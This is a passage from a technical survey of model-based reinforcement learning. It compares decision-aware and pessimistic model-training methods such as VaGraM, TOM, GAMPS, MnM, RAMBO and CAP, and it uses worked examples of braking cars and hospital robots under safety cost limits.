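The first two predictions have the same squared error, but VaGraM penalises one 10,000 times as heavily as the other. The third is a false solution of the Taylor loss, and VaGraM rejects it.

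The derivation assumes a deterministic model and an environment with little randomness. At the hospital robot's blind corner, the states with a clear corridor and a blocked one are far apart, so the slope of the value function at one is a poor predictor of the value at the other.

### Small models and distracting dimensions

Voelcker and colleagues tested VaGraM on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a policy trained on short simulated rollouts. With the standard model for this task, an ensemble of networks with four layers of 200 neurons, VaGraM and likelihood training did equally well. When the networks had only two layers of 64 neurons, the policy could not keep the robot upright even briefly with likelihood training, while VaGraM's return barely fell.

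Only part of VaGraM's improvement comes from the weights. Its model is deterministic, and when the models were small, a deterministic model trained with plain squared error also did much better than the usual probabilistic one, though not as well as VaGraM.

In another test, the state included extra dimensions that were irrelevant to the task and hard to predict. Adding five of these dimensions did not affect either method. With 15, VaGraM earned significantly more reward than likelihood training. With 20, neither method could reliably keep the robot upright, because the value function no longer distinguished the relevant dimensions from the irrelevant ones.

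A bug affected the published results on the wider set of simulated robots. In the corrected results, VaGraM matches likelihood training on the HalfCheetah and Walker tasks but is unstable on Ant, where the value gradient varies sharply from one data point to the next. A normalisation method fixed the instability on Ant but worsened performance on the other two tasks.

### Weighting transitions by where the policy goes

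A different family of methods weights whole transitions by their relevance to the current policy. Wei and colleagues call this distribution correction. The ideal weight is

$$\omega(s,a)=\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_b}(s,a)},$$

where $d^{\pi}$ is how often the current policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $d^{\pi_b}$ is how often the behaviour policy did. Suppose 2% of the braking car's recorded stops were on ice, but its current policy takes it into the mountains, where half of them are. Each recorded stop on ice then has a weight of $0.5/0.02=25$, and each stop on dry road has a weight of about 0.51. If the current policy avoids ice and makes only 0.2% of its stops there, the weight on ice drops to 0.1.

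The difficulty is estimating $\omega$ with little or no data from the current policy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Alternating Offline Model Training and Policy Learning*, do it with a fixed dataset. Their method, AMPL, starts from the fact that an agent can be in a state only if it started there or arrived from another state. This gives a recursion for $\omega$, much like the one for value. They multiply both sides by the current estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the reward value of an action and take averages:

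$$\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[\omega(s,a)\,Q(s,a)\big]=\gamma\,\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[\omega(s,a)\,Q(s',a')\big]+(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{\text{start}}\big[Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $a'$ is an action that the current policy would take in $s'$. A network for $\omega$ learns to close the gap between the two sides. One equation about averages cannot determine a whole function, so the weights remain only loosely constrained. The proof that the underlying recursion converges also requires a finite problem and a policy close to the behaviour policy. AMPL alternates between refitting the model with these weights and improving the policy, and Yang and colleagues report competitive returns on standard recordings of simulated robots.

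Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2022), in *Live in the Moment*, avoid estimating visits, which they consider unreliable with few samples. Their method, PDML, stores every past policy and compares the actions that it and the current policy would choose across all recorded states. The weight on a past policy's data is inversely proportional to the average difference, and the current policy's own data get the largest weight. In an earlier test, they had found that a standard model was less accurate on the current policy's data than on the full history, and that training it to convergence barely helped. PDML reduced this error and raised returns:

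| Task | Equal weights | Weights that decay with age (best of four rates) | PDML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,126 | 3,383 | 3,641 |
| Walker | 4,366 | 4,643 | 5,304 |
| Humanoid | 4,148 | 5,198 | 5,885 |

Simply favouring recent data gave 30–60% of the improvement. Training on only the quarter of samples with the highest estimated value did worse than PDML on both tasks where the team tried it. Wang and colleagues warn that a model fitted so closely to the current policy may generalise poorly on tasks that require exploration.

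Recent data are not always the most relevant, so Ma, Sivakumar and colleagues (2023) weight each transition separately in *Learning Policy-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Transition Occupancy Matching*. Their method, TOM, trains a classifier to distinguish the last 1,000 transitions from the rest of the data. If the classifier gives a transition a 0.9 probability of being recent, the implied ratio of visits is $0.9/0.1=9$. A second network acts like a value function for relevance, so the weight also reflects where a transition leads.

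Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a car on a road through rocky ground. A linear model is good enough for the road but not for the rocks, and most of the data come from random driving over the whole map. TOM gave the rocks little weight and led to a far better policy than equal weighting. It also did best overall on four of five simulated robots, with at least 60% more reward than equal weighting on Humanoid. These results use four random seeds and plot the best return so far, so they would not show a policy that later got worse. In the same comparison, one version of VaGraM did poorly on every task except Ant, the reverse of what Voelcker and colleagues found, so VaGraM is evidently sensitive to how it is implemented.

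Visitation weights do not depend on reward, so unlike VaGraM's weights, they do not leave out a state dimension just because it affects only cost. But they are small for hazardous states that the current policy avoids. For example, if the cost limit is meant to keep a car off rocks, a model that fits only the road may predict that the rocks are just as easy to drive on, and the next policy could then drive across them.

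### Weighting by policy gradient

Some parts of the environment matter little because the policy has nothing left to learn there. D'Oro, Metelli and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-Aware Model-based Policy Search*, derive weights from a bound on the error in the policy gradient, the direction in which the algorithm adjusts the policy. For step $t$ of a recorded trajectory, the weight is

$$\omega_t=\gamma^t\;\prod_{l=0}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_l\mid s_l)}{\pi_b(a_l\mid s_l)}\;\sum_{l=0}^{t}\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_l\mid s_l)\big\| ,$$

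where $\theta$ now stands for the policy's parameters. The product is large if the current policy would probably have taken the same actions as the behaviour policy. The sum is large if the trajectory has passed through states where a change in the parameters would noticeably change the choice of action.

The method, GAMPS, was tested on a five-by-five grid whose two halves respond to movement commands in opposite ways. The model knew the action but not the agent's position, so it could not predict movement accurately in both halves. In the lower half, the policy was already deterministic and had nothing to learn. GAMPS gave transitions there little weight, and its policies did better than those learned with a likelihood-trained model at every dataset size tested.

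GAMPS also had the highest average return in a minigolf game with a linear model and two surfaces of different friction, a setup much like the braking car's problem. Overshooting the hole ended the game with a penalty of 100. The final policy reached the hole most of the time, but average return does not show how often each method overshot.

A long product of ratios can become very large. If the current policy is twice as likely as the behaviour policy to take each recorded action, the product after 20 steps is about a million. A few trajectories then dominate the loss. D'Oro and colleagues suggest stopping when the effective sample size gets too small. A common formula for this size is $(\sum_i\omega_i)^2/\sum_i\omega_i^2$, which equals the number of samples when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one sample dominates.

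*Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) takes a more direct approach, training the model so that the policy gradient computed in it matches the one in the real environment. In 2022, Voelcker and colleagues wrote that neither this method nor GAMPS had shown strong results beyond toy problems.

### Replacing reward value with cost value

VaGraM's derivation works for any smooth value function, so an engineer could add a second term that uses the cost value:

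$$\sum_i\sum_j\Big(\frac{\partial V_C(s_i')}{\partial s_j}\Big)^2\big(\hat s'_{ij}-s'_{ij}\big)^2 .$$

The weights should treat the reward and cost terms separately. Suppose moving closer to a wall raises the robot's reward value by 5 per metre and its cost value by 1 per metre. With a multiplier of $\lambda = 5$, the penalised value $V_R-\lambda V_C$ is flat, so weights based on its slope would be zero even though the robot is trading safety for speed there.

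A constraint cost of 0 or 1 cannot supply the weights itself, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the boundary, where it is undefined. The cost value is smoother, since chance blurs the boundary, but often not smooth enough. Suppose the car brakes on dry road from 10 m/s and must not cross a line. It needs 6.25 m on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Its cost value is the probability of crossing:

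| Distance to the line | Cost value | Slope per metre (size) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 m | 0.99997 | 0.0003 | 0.00000007 |
| 6.25 m | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 7.25 m | 0.023 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| 8.25 m | 0.00003 | 0.0003 | 0.00000007 |

Suppose the recorded distance was 4.25 m and the model predicts 8.25 m. A violation is nearly certain at the first distance and nearly impossible at the second, yet the weighted loss is only about 0.000001. A 10 cm error at 6.25 m gets a loss of 0.006, more than 5,000 times as much. The plain value-aware loss for the 4 m error would be nearly 1. The Taylor expansion that makes VaGraM stable is accurate only for small errors, not for errors as large as mistaking ice for dry road.

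The weights would also depend on a learned cost value, which is least reliable where data are scarce. In Shmueli and Shperberg's one-step problem, the cost predictor outputs 0 for both actions. The slope is therefore also zero, and the hazard the agent has missed gets no weight.

VaGraM could make this worse because Voelcker and colleagues cap the size of the value gradient at its 95th percentile to keep training stable. If the cost gradient is steep in fewer than 5% of recorded states, an ordinary state will set the cap, and most of the extra weight near the limit will disappear.

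### Seeking out data near the limit

Instead of relying on a gradient, engineers can decide which situations are critical and make sure the data include them. Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023), in *C-MCTS*, call a state cost-critical if the choice of action there decides whether the expected cost stays within the limit. In symbols, with $Q_C(s,a)$ as the cost value of an action,

$$\min_a Q_C(s,a)\;<\;d\;<\;\max_a Q_C(s,a).$$

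This definition excludes states where every action is safe and states where it is too late to avoid a violation. Parthasarathy and colleagues note that cost-critical states are rare under any policy. To find more of them, they run a planner in a detailed simulator while adjusting the multiplier, which produces some trajectories that exceed the cost limit, some that stay well below it and many that come close to it. They train an ensemble of cost critics on all of this data. In operation, the planner discards any branch whose predicted cost exceeds the limit.

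In one test, an agent crossed a grid where wind could push it into unsafe squares. The planner's model had no wind, while the critics had trained in a simulator with slightly too little. The agent took a sheltered route and had no violations. An earlier planner, which estimated cost from the windless model, sometimes took the windy route and violated the limit. In this test, the agent was safe without any correction to the planner's model because a separate critic, trained on better data, estimated the cost.

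A weakness of the method is that when the critics disagree too much about an action, the planner ignores their estimate and treats the action as safe. With a strict threshold for disagreement, the planner ignored most of the estimates and exceeded the cost limit.

The same kind of data could train a world model, but the choice of what to oversample matters. Suppose a person steps out at the hospital robot's blind corner one time in ten, and the engineer counts each of those transitions nine times. A likelihood-trained model will learn a probability of 0.5. Counting every approach to the corner nine times, whatever happened next, leaves the probability at 0.1. Weights should therefore depend on the state and action rather than the outcome, as the definition of cost-critical states does. VaGraM's weights do depend on the outcome, because VaGraM computes the slope at the recorded next state.

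Bai and colleagues describe similar trade-offs for classifiers that predict danger. Oversampling rare events can cause overfitting, and re-weighting tends to cause false alarms. Their alternative removes the easy samples in stages. For the simulated lander, the first stage discarded 95% of the safe samples and kept 99% of the critical ones, which cut the imbalance from 12,600 to 1 to about 630 to 1. After all three stages, the classifier correctly identified 99.1% of safe samples and 99.2% of critical ones. At the original imbalance, it still raises roughly 120 false alarms for every critical sample it catches.

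Oversampling by outcome is legitimate if the engineer later divides out the extra weight. Safety testers do this when estimating how often a system fails. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) simulated a car with automatic braking whose obstacle detector sometimes misses the vehicle ahead. The car never crashed in 10,000 ordinary runs. They then trained a sampler to make the detector miss more often at moments when a miss could lead to a crash. They scored each run by the smallest distance between the cars, so they could measure the sampler's progress even from runs without a crash. After ten rounds of 100 runs, 52 of the next 100 runs ended in a crash. Dividing out the extra weight gave an estimated crash probability of about $5\times10^{-15}$, with a standard error nearly as large.

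A cruder sampler caused 77 crashes in 100 runs, but they were so improbable that the estimate was $3\times10^{-48}$. Data full of violations are therefore of little use if the violations are not the ones likely to happen. Innes and Ramamoorthy also ran into huge weights. While training the sampler, they raised each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which reduces the spread but also removes part of the intended correction.

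### Refitting the braking model

The constant braking model from earlier predicts 7.88 m/s² on every road, although the car brakes at 8 m/s² on dry road and 2 m/s² on ice. Suppose the engineer counts each stop on ice 49 times, the ratio that visitation weighting gave for the policy that makes half its stops on ice. Ice and dry road now have equal total weight, so least squares predicts the midpoint, 5 m/s². From 10 m/s, the planner allows 10 m for stopping, but on ice the car needs 25 m.

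| Weight on ice | Predicted braking | Planned stop | Speed at the obstacle, on ice | Effective share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.88 m/s² | 6.3 m | 8.6 m/s | 100% |
| 49 | 5.00 m/s² | 10.0 m | 7.7 m/s | 7.8% |
| 490 | 2.55 m/s² | 19.6 m | 4.6 m/s | 2.4% |
| 4,900 | 2.06 m/s² | 24.3 m | 1.7 m/s | 2.0% |

The last column is the effective sample size as a share of all recorded stops. At a weight of 49, a hundred stops have an effective sample size of about eight. The unweighted squared error also rises from 0.71 to 9. On dry road the car now brakes 3.75 m earlier than it needs to, and on ice it still hits the obstacle, though at a slightly lower speed.

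No finite weight prevents the collision. Weighted least squares always predicts a weighted average of 8 and 2, which is more than 2, so the model always overestimates braking on ice. Changing the weights reduces the error on one road but increases it on the other. Penalising overestimates 49 times as heavily as underestimates does not help either if the loss is still squared. The model overestimates braking only for the stops on ice, so the best prediction is again 5.

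To get a prediction on the safe side, the engineer has to estimate something other than an average, such as a low quantile of the data. One way is to use absolute error instead of squared error and penalise overestimates more than 49 times as heavily as underestimates. The best single prediction is then exactly 2, so the car plans for its weakest recorded braking and stops in time. The required factor grows as the hazard gets rarer, to about 5,000 if ice makes up 0.02% of the data, and with no ice in the data no factor is large enough. The car also has to allow 25 m for stopping on every road. A model that takes the road surface as an input avoids this and needs no weights.

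## Can one objective train the model and the policy together?

With a weighted loss, the model and the policy still have separate objectives, and neither guarantees anything about real return. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) proposes a single objective for both. It is a lower bound on real return, so a policy that scores well on it must also earn a high real return, however inaccurate the model is.

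### Deriving the bound

Suppose the hospital robot takes a lift. Half the time the lift is free and the robot earns a reward of 9, and half the time it is busy and the robot earns 1, so the real return is 5. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, meaning all the states and actions of one trip, and $R(\tau)$ its return. The trajectory has probability $P(\tau)$ when the policy runs in reality and $\hat P(\tau)$ when it runs in the model. We can write the average over real trips as a weighted average over the model's trips:

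$$\log J_R(\pi)=\log\mathbb E_{\hat P}\Big[\frac{P(\tau)}{\hat P(\tau)}\,R(\tau)\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\hat P}\Big[\log R(\tau)+\log\frac{P(\tau)}{\hat P(\tau)}\Big].$$

The second step uses Jensen's inequality: the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. This step requires positive returns. Taking the logarithm doesn't change which policy is best.

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the probabilities of its starting state, the policy's choices and the transitions. The first two are the same in the model as in reality, so they cancel, and only the ratios of transition probabilities remain. Discounting takes one more step. A discounted sum of rewards equals $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the expected reward at a random moment, if the trip has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of ending at each step. Applying Jensen's inequality to the random moment as well gives

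$$\log J_R(\pi)\ge\mathbb E_{\hat P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big((1-\gamma)\log r(s_t,a_t)+\log\frac{p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{\hat p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}\Big)\Big]-\log(1-\gamma).$$

The policy therefore trains inside the model on a corrected reward, which is lower for transitions that are more likely in the model than in reality. The model maximises the same expression. The bound can be loose, because the corrections add up over a trip. If the model's divergence from reality is 0.01 at every step and $\gamma=0.99$, the corrections add up to 1, which lowers the bound on return by a factor of 2.7.

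The real transition probabilities are unknown, so Eysenbach and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish real transitions from the model's. As in TOM, the classifier's output gives the ratio. If it assigns a transition a probability of 0.2 of being real, the correction is $\log(0.2/0.8)\approx-1.39$. The model learns to produce transitions that the classifier classifies as real, as in a generative adversarial network (GAN), and that also lead to high-value states. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is optimal.

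### Why the best model is optimistic

In the lift example, without discounting, the bound depends on the model as follows:

| Model's probability that the lift is free | Return inside the model | Lower bound on real return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.99 | 8.9 | 4.7 |

The best bound comes from a model whose probabilities are proportional to $P(\tau)R(\tau)$, not from the correct model. Here those probabilities are 9 to 1 in favour of a free lift, and the bound equals the real return. The return inside that model is 8.2, which is far too high, but the correction removes the excess.

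Eysenbach and colleagues prove the formula $P(\tau)R(\tau)$ for a more complicated version of the bound, in which the discount factor is also learned. For the discounted bound above, the best model multiplies each real transition probability by $e^{\gamma V(s')}$, where $V$ is the value of the corrected reward, then rescales the results to sum to one, so it also favours high-value states. If the environment is deterministic, each transition has only one possible outcome, so the best model is the true one.

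An optimistic model can help a policy find a distant reward, because imagined trajectories reach it more often. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this on a ten-by-ten grid where random moves replaced half of the agent's own, with a reward of 10 at the goal and 0.001 elsewhere. In the optimistic model, the random moves tended to lead towards the goal, and the agent solved the task sooner than one that learned from a perfect model. However, they computed the optimistic model from the true transition probabilities, so the test doesn't show that an agent can learn such a model from data.

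### An earlier objective on the wrong side

Chow, Ryu and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Model-based Policy Optimization*, had already trained a model and a policy with one objective. Their method, VMBPO, uses the return itself where the later bound has its logarithm:

$$\mathbb E_{\hat P}\Big[\eta R(\tau)+\log\frac{P(\tau)}{\hat P(\tau)}\Big]\;\le\;\log\mathbb E_P\big[e^{\eta R(\tau)}\big],$$

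where $\eta$ is a positive constant. The best model makes the two sides equal. But the right-hand side is at least $\eta$ times the real return, again by Jensen's inequality, so the maximised objective overestimates return. When $\eta$ is small, dividing it by $\eta$ gives roughly the average return plus $\eta/2$ times the variance, which rewards gambling. With $\eta=1$, the lift scores 8.3. The robot would choose it over a ramp with a certain reward of 8, although the lift's real return is only 5.

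Eysenbach and colleagues found this behaviour in a test with three states. One state gave slightly more reward than another, but wind blew the agent out of it half the time. The agent trained with VMBPO chose the windy state, while the agent trained with their own method, MnM, chose the calm one and received more reward.

Chow and colleagues reported that their method earned higher returns than MBPO, which fits its model by likelihood. On Hopper it scored 2,695 to MBPO's 2,203. The differences on Walker (3,592 to 3,575) and HalfCheetah (10,712 to 10,652) were negligible beside standard deviations of about 800 to 1,300.

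### What the robot experiments tested

The correction can keep a policy away from places where the model is wrong. On a 15-by-15 grid with obstacles, Eysenbach and colleagues forced the model to make the same predictions throughout each three-by-three block, so it could not represent the obstacles accurately. The agent went around the obstacles and reached the goal with the correction, but tried to walk through a wall without it.

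On simulated robots, though, the correction discouraged exploration and hurt performance, so the researchers dropped it from the policy's reward. Without it, the lower bound no longer applies, and the model and the policy no longer share an objective. This version, MnM-approx, did about as well as MBPO on three locomotion tasks and better than VMBPO (one-sided $p$-values of 0.04 or less). On four manipulation tasks with a robot claw, it beat MBPO on all four ($p\le0.03$) and a model-free method on two ($p\le0.02$).

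Eysenbach and colleagues think their method did better on the claw task because its GAN-like model predicted contact more accurately. If so, these results are evidence for using a better predictor rather than for the joint objective. The model was also optimistic in a deterministic pushing task, where in theory it should not be. It predicted that the puck would slide towards the robot arm before the arm touched it. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity.

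### The same inequality cannot certify a cost limit

The derivation gives a lower bound on return, which is what a guarantee on return requires. If we replace reward with constraint cost, we get a lower bound on cost, but guaranteeing that a policy stays within its cost limit requires an upper bound. A lower bound can only show that the policy exceeds the limit, and usually it can't show even that, because the logarithm of a cost of zero is minus infinity.

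An optimistic model also tends to underestimate cost when accidents and low rewards go together. Suppose the robot's expected constraint cost is 0.2 when the lift is busy, because it has to squeeze in among people, and 0 when the lift is free. The lift is busy half the time, so the real expected cost is 0.1. The best model for the return bound predicts a busy lift only 10% of the time, so the imagined cost is 0.02 and the policy seems to meet a limit of 0.05.

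The classifier's ratio could correct this estimate if the program used it as a weight: $0.1\times(0.5/0.1)\times0.2=0.1$, the correct cost. Wei and colleagues describe a method called DAM that weights reward in this way. Over a long trip the weights multiply, as they do in GAMPS, and this can make the estimate erratic. No single model is best for estimating both return and cost. A weighted estimate of return is least erratic when the model's probabilities are proportional to $P(\tau)R(\tau)$, the real probability of a trip times its return. For cost, the best probabilities are proportional to real probability times cost, which here means a model in which the lift is always busy.

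VMBPO's inequality, which was on the wrong side for return, is on the right side for cost. Writing $C(\tau)$ for the total cost of a trip,

$$J_C(\pi)\;\le\;\frac1\eta\log\mathbb E_P\big[e^{\eta C(\tau)}\big]=\max_{\hat P}\Big\{\mathbb E_{\hat P}[C(\tau)]-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,P)\Big\}.$$

Training the model now means searching for accidents, and the bound is valid only if the search finds the maximum. If it stops short, the result is smaller and may be below the real cost. The bound is also loose for rare, severe accidents. In the earlier case of ten collisions on one trip in a hundred, the real cost is 0.1. The bound is 5.4 with $\eta=1$ and 0.17 with $\eta=0.1$, but lowering $\eta$ amplifies any error in the estimated divergence.

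### Bounding the probability of a safe trip

Another option is to bound the probability that a whole trip is safe. A lower bound is what we need here, because it limits the probability of an accident from above. Eysenbach and colleagues derive a similar bound for reaching a goal. For safety, the same argument gives

$$\log P(\text{safe})\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\hat P}\Big[\log \mathbf 1_{\text{safe}}(\tau)+\sum_t\log\frac{p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{\hat p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}\Big],$$

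where $\mathbf 1_{\text{safe}}$ is 1 for a safe trip and 0 otherwise. If the model gives any probability at all to an unsafe trip, the bound is minus infinity. A model with Gaussian noise always does, since it gives some probability to every state.

This policy must therefore never have an accident in the model. The first term is then zero, and the bound becomes $-\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,P)$. The best such model is the real distribution of trips with the unsafe ones removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up, which makes the bound exact. Because its imagined cost is always zero, all the information about danger is in the correction, which comes from the classifier.

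The classifier would have to be very precise. Certifying that at most 1% of trips have an accident requires a total divergence of at most 0.01, or 0.00001 per step on a trip of 1,000 steps. If the risk is spread evenly, the correct output for a safe transition is 0.4999975. A classifier that is off by 0.0001 in the same direction at every step changes the total by 0.4, which is 40 times the limit.

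### Pessimism away from the data

Instead of an optimistic model with a correction, an agent can use a model that is pessimistic wherever data are lacking. Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, provide a decomposition that suggests when this helps. They compare the learned policy $\pi$ with an expert policy $\pi^*$. In terms of reward, the expert's advantage is

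$$(1-\gamma)\big[J_R(\pi^*)-J_R(\pi)\big]=A+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[\hat V(\hat s')-\hat V(s')\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\hat V(s')-\hat V(\hat s')\big].$$

Here $\hat V$ is the policy's reward value inside the model, $\hat s'$ is the model's next state and $s'$ is the real one. The term $A$ measures how much better the expert's actions are than the policy's own under the model, averaged over the states the expert visits. The next term is large if the model overestimates value in states the policy visits, and the last is large if it underestimates value in states the expert visits. An older decomposition also required the expert's value inside the model, which is unknown.

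Wei and colleagues read this as calling for a model that is optimistic on the recorded data and pessimistic elsewhere. They attribute a loss that trains such a model to the paper's method, LAMPS, but Vemula and colleagues define LAMPS as fitting its model by likelihood. LAMPS instead changes the policy's training, which uses only states from a chosen set, such as an expert's demonstrations. On simulated robots, it found better policies with less real data than a version of MBPO with the same model fitting, so the gain came from the change in policy training.

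A second version, LAMPS-MM, does change the model's loss. The new loss is the absolute difference in $\hat V$ between the model's next states and the recorded one. In one test, the agent had to choose between a model that was wrong only at the decisive first step and one that was right there but wrong everywhere else. Likelihood favoured the first model, while LAMPS-MM came to favour the second. LAMPS-MM requires computing the policy's value inside the model, which is hard in large problems.

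The decomposition also holds for constraint cost, with the signs reversed. If the reference is a policy known to be safe, the engineer can estimate two of the three terms from that policy's records. The third term is how much the model underestimates cost in the states the new policy will visit, and the engineer may not be able to estimate it from those records.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, train a pessimistic model explicitly, for an agent that has only a fixed dataset. The model minimises

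$$w\,\hat J_R(\pi)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\hat p(s_i',r_i\mid s_i,a_i),$$

while the policy maximises return inside the model. With a small weight $w$, the likelihood term dominates on recorded transitions. Far from the data, little opposes the first term, so the model learns to predict bad outcomes there. The underlying theory considers every model that stays close to the likelihood-trained one on the data. With high probability this set contains the truth, and the worst return in the set is then a lower bound on the real return. The practical algorithm fixes $w$ instead of enforcing the set, so it only approximates this guarantee.

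RAMBO's normalised scores on twelve datasets from three simulated robots totalled 826, compared with 694 without the adversarial term and 773 for the best competing method. RAMBO's settings were chosen by testing in the real environment, and its total fell to 786 when they were chosen from the data alone. On six maze datasets, RAMBO scored 67, while the best model-free method scored 378. Rigter and colleagues suggest that model-based methods may be too aggressive in the mazes and hit the walls.

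A model trained to be pessimistic about reward can still be optimistic about cost. Suppose the robot enters an unfamiliar corridor that could lead to open floor, a spot beside the wall or a slow stretch, with the same values as before. RAMBO's model would learn to predict the slow stretch, because it has the lowest reward value (8, compared with 10 for the other two), and the imagined cost would be zero.

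### Adding model error to predicted cost

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound real cost from above. Their method, CAP, adds a penalty for model error to the predicted cost:

$$J_C(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{\hat P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\,\beta\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\beta$ is the largest possible cost value, and $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as the model's error in predicting the next state. Much like the exact decomposition of the gap between imagined and real cost, the proof compares model and reality one step at a time, but it replaces each step's error with its worst case. The average is over states visited inside the model, so an engineer can compute it before running the policy in reality. If the right-hand side is within the limit, so is the real cost. The bound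 takes the cost function as given and covers only errors in the transitions.

When states and actions are few, counting visits gives a suitable penalty. If the agent has tried an action $n$ times in a state, then with probability $1-\delta$ it is enough to set

$$u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|}{8\,n}\,\ln\frac{4\,|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal A|}{\delta}},$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. A slightly larger penalty covers every policy used during training.

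The penalty is far too large to use. For example, with 64 states, 4 actions, $\delta=0.05$ and $\beta=100$ (from a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step), the penalty is about 28 per step after 1,000 visits to each state-action pair. Reducing it to 0.01 would take nearly 8 billion visits to each pair. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may have no solution with a penalty this large.

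In practice, CAP uses a penalty of $\kappa/\sqrt n$ and adjusts $\kappa$ after each episode by adding a multiple of the real cost minus the limit. Many methods update the multiplier by the same rule, but here it adjusts the penalty on uncertain actions rather than on harmful ones. In Shmueli and Shperberg's one-step problem, which no multiplier can solve, a rising $\kappa$ could correct the policy, as long as the unsafe action is estimated to be uncertain. For simulated robots, CAP takes $u$ from the largest noise level that any network in an ensemble predicts, which may be small in a state missing from the training data.

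Adjusting $\kappa$ gives up the guarantee, because the penalty falls whenever cost is below the limit. It still worked well on an eight-by-eight grid, where CAP came close to the best possible return without a single violation in 100 training runs. Every fixed $\kappa$ led to some violations. On larger tasks, Ma and colleagues compared CAP with two methods that use no model:

| Task and cost limit | Method | Real steps | Return | Final cost | Episodes over the limit |
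|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 152 | CAP | 100,000 | 1,456 | 144.3 | 1.7 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,437 | 150.7 | 108 |
| | FOCOPS | 1,000,000 | 1,591 | 160.2 | 203 |
| Car racing, 0 | CAP | 200,000 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101 |
| | FOCOPS | 1,000,000 | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 |

An episode has 1,000 steps, so CAP broke the speed limit in fewer than 2% of its episodes on HalfCheetah, compared with 11% and 20% for the other two methods. In the racing game, CAP's improvement over FOCOPS came mostly from shorter training. CAP skidded in 47% of its episodes and FOCOPS in 58%, while PPO-Lagrangian never learned to drive.

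### Return and cost in one objective

CAP changes only the policy's constraint and still trains its model by likelihood. There seems to be no published objective that trains the model and the policy jointly for return under a cost limit. RAMBO's theory suggests one candidate. Let $\mathcal M$ be the set of models that fit the data almost as well as the likelihood-trained model does, and solve

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\hat p\in\mathcal M}\hat J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{\hat p\in\mathcal M}\hat J_C(\pi)\le d .$$

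If $\mathcal M$ contains the true model, every policy that meets this constraint also meets the real limit, and its real return is at least the return in the objective. As in robust control, $\mathcal M$ has to be small enough that some useful policy is still feasible.

The minimum return and the maximum cost generally require two different models. In the unfamiliar corridor, the worst model for return predicts the slow stretch, and the worst model for cost predicts the spot beside the wall. Training one adversarial model on the penalised value $V_R-\lambda V_C$ would be simpler, but it can miss the hazard. The slow stretch has a penalised value of 8 and the spot beside the wall has $10-\lambda$, so the model predicts the slow stretch whenever $\lambda$ is below 2. The imagined cost is then zero, so a multiplier that starts below 2 and is updated from imagined cost will never rise far enough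 for the model to predict the spot beside the wall.

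## Can a model be trained through the planner that uses it?

Joint objectives score a model by a bound on real return. Bilevel training scores it by the real return of the actions that a planner chooses with it. An inner problem finds the best actions under the model, and an outer problem changes the model so that those actions do better in reality:

$$\max_\theta\ J_R\big(a^*(\theta)\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad a^*(\theta)=\arg\max_a\ \hat J_R(a;\theta).$$

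Training a model through its planner accounts for how the model changes the controller, which iterative identification leaves out. This is difficult because the planner is a search procedure, and training requires the derivative of the search result with respect to the model. One way to compute it is to unroll the planner, recording every step of the search and differentiating through all of them. The implicit function theorem gives the same derivative from the final result alone.

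### A gradient from one parameter

Suppose the hospital robot has to move a trolley 1 m. A push of size $a$ moves it $a$ metres in reality, but the model predicts $\theta a$ metres. The planner minimises the squared distance from the target plus a charge for effort, $(\theta a-1)^2+0.25a^2$. At its best push, the slope of this cost is zero:

$$g(a,\theta)=2\theta(\theta a-1)+0.5\,a=0.$$

If $\theta$ changes slightly, the best push must change so that $g$ stays at zero, which gives

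$$\frac{da}{d\theta}=-\frac{\partial g/\partial\theta}{\partial g/\partial a}=-\frac{4\theta a-2}{2\theta^2+0.5}.$$

With $\theta=2$, the best push is 0.47, and its slope with respect to $\theta$ is −0.21. The real cost, $(a-1)^2+0.25a^2$, has a slope of −0.82 at that push. The product of the two slopes, 0.17, is the slope of the real cost with respect to $\theta$, so the outer problem should lower $\theta$. This result doesn't depend on how many steps the planner took, as long as it found the best push.

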